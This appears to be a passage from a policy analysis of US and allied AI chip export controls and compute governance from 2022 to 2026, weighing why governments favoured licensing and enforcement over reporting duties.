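BIS handled eight of the ten main federal compute measures of 2022 to 2025. The exceptions were the research pilot, which went to the National Science Foundation, and the AI exports programme, run by the International Trade Administration. An agency that works mainly through licences will tend to address problems by requiring licences, and its staff will know how to write those rules quickly.

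Other governments provide better evidence than the US federal government that policymakers worked with the powers they already had. The European Commission has little power over exports, which EU members mostly control themselves, but it can regulate products sold in the single market. It built a reporting system for model developers, backed by the power to take models off the market. California and New York cannot control chip exports, and they also chose reporting duties. Japan and the Netherlands had important makers of chipmaking tools and national export licensing systems, and they used those systems.

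However, having a tool does not mean an agency will use it. BIS was responsible for the surveys and the reporting proposals as well as the bans. Much of the pressure for the main restrictions came from outside BIS. Sullivan worked at the White House, and BIS attributes the November 2026 rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Officials outside Commerce have accused the department of holding enforcement back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Unnamed officials told Axios Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had resisted it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that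 Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

Trump offered a less damaging interpretation, suggesting that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that Lutnick will testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Even if the critics are right, the dispute shows only that one department could slow a restriction, not why the government preferred restrictions.

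### Measures issued too late

Companies did not have to comply with the diffusion framework until nearly four months into Trump's term, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave them a year to meet some requirements. By May 2025 no company had received chips under a quota and few had spent much on meeting the conditions, so the new administration could abandon the framework without disrupting a working system.

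The October 2022 bans had been in force for 27 months when Trump returned to office. Nvidia had designed products around the thresholds, exporters had built compliance departments, and allied governments had adopted their own controls. These changes would have made the bans harder to repeal, whatever Trump thought of them.

But the second Trump administration kept two late measures, and later made one of them, the foundry rule, stricter. BIS had issued that rule in the same week as the diffusion framework, and the other measure, the December 2024 package, seven weeks before the inauguration. The foundry rule is the most useful comparison because it shared the framework's agency, statute and timing. It differed mainly in whom it affected, since it addressed chips that might reach Chinese designers, while the framework's quotas covered more than a hundred countries.

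A shortage of time cannot explain why Commerce has not issued a final rule on the cloud proposal. The first order behind it also came at the very end of a term, but Biden kept it. Commerce then had almost four years under Biden and nearly two more under Trump to finish the customer checks.

The American response to Megaspeed shows how timing and law can together push policy toward enforcement. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. The rule went on public display within a week of his resignation, though officials had been working on it for some time. A government that wants to act during a scandal has an obvious reason to choose a licence requirement, which can take effect in days, over a reporting duty, which may take years.

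### Whether there was a lean at all

A sceptic could say that policy did not lean toward enforcement. Governments adopted more measures on allocation than on visibility or enforcement, and spent more public money on it. BIS enforced the early bans with a small staff, and smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips despite the bans. From May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the quotas, approved large sales to the Gulf, and set up a programme to promote American AI abroad.

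The sceptic's strongest evidence is the licensing of chips for China itself. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, under 21 licence applications, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Defense Department has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

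An H200 counts as about one H100 by TPP, and an MI325X as about 1.3. The approvals therefore covered at least a third more computing power than all the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Beijing held back most of the imports, but the American government was evidently willing to supply a great deal of compute that had been illegal to sell under its own rules a year earlier.

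The same figures also count against the sceptic. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips under those applications:

879,868 ÷ 3,400,000 ≈ 26%

BIS was still withholding about three-quarters of what the companies wanted to sell. The ban on Blackwell chips remained, and the November 2026 rule extended licensing to remote access. Four days after that rule went on display, Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed for older chips. He had also wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, so he seems to have wanted the government to apply its existing limits more firmly rather than lower them.

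When the US government wanted to influence who had compute abroad, it nearly always did so by requiring an export licence, but it repeatedly changed its mind about how strict to be. After January 2025 it had no comparable system at home. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expanding controls since 2022, interrupted by "fits and starts", but the H200 decision is a large interruption, and the government did not steadily pursue denial.

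### Which explanations hold up

The legal explanation is strongest as an account of speed. The exemption is in the statute, and BIS used it for bans in 2022 and 2024, for both January 2025 rules, and in January and November 2026. This almost certainly made export controls easier to adopt than a general reporting duty. It explains much less about which measures a later government kept.

The focus on China and the distribution of costs are the best candidate explanations for why policy leaned toward enforcement. The Trump administration kept the late measures directed at China and dropped the one that also restricted allies and American cloud companies. It is hard to say which consideration mattered more, because the same measures tended to satisfy both. Nvidia's success in reopening sales suggests that costs to an American company could sometimes outweigh the wish to deny China chips. The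 fate of the reporting rule, which would have cost very little, suggests that a general dislike of regulating American AI companies mattered more than the expense.

Institutions probably influenced the form of the measures, and European and state laws are better evidence of this than US federal policy. Nobody tracks every chip because it isn't feasible, but feasibility doesn't explain why nobody lists the largest clusters. Some measures came late, which made them easy to abandon once a new administration disliked them, though lateness was clearly not enough by itself.

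None of these conclusions deserves great confidence. The ten federal measures are a weaker sample than their number suggests, because one agency handled eight of them and a single change of president contributed to most of the failures. If Biden's party had won the 2024 election, BIS might well have finalized the quarterly reporting requirement in 2025, and the contrast between visibility and enforcement would look much weaker. The officials' statements are also imperfect evidence, since governments tend to cite national security to justify export controls, whatever their other aims.

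Congress may soon provide a better test. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers had been trying to add the Chip Security Act and other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. The act's location checks are a visibility measure, but they target diversion to China and would mostly burden chip sellers and foreign owners. If the act passes while a reporting duty on American developers remains out of reach, the obstacle to visibility was probably who had to report, rather than reluctance to collect information.
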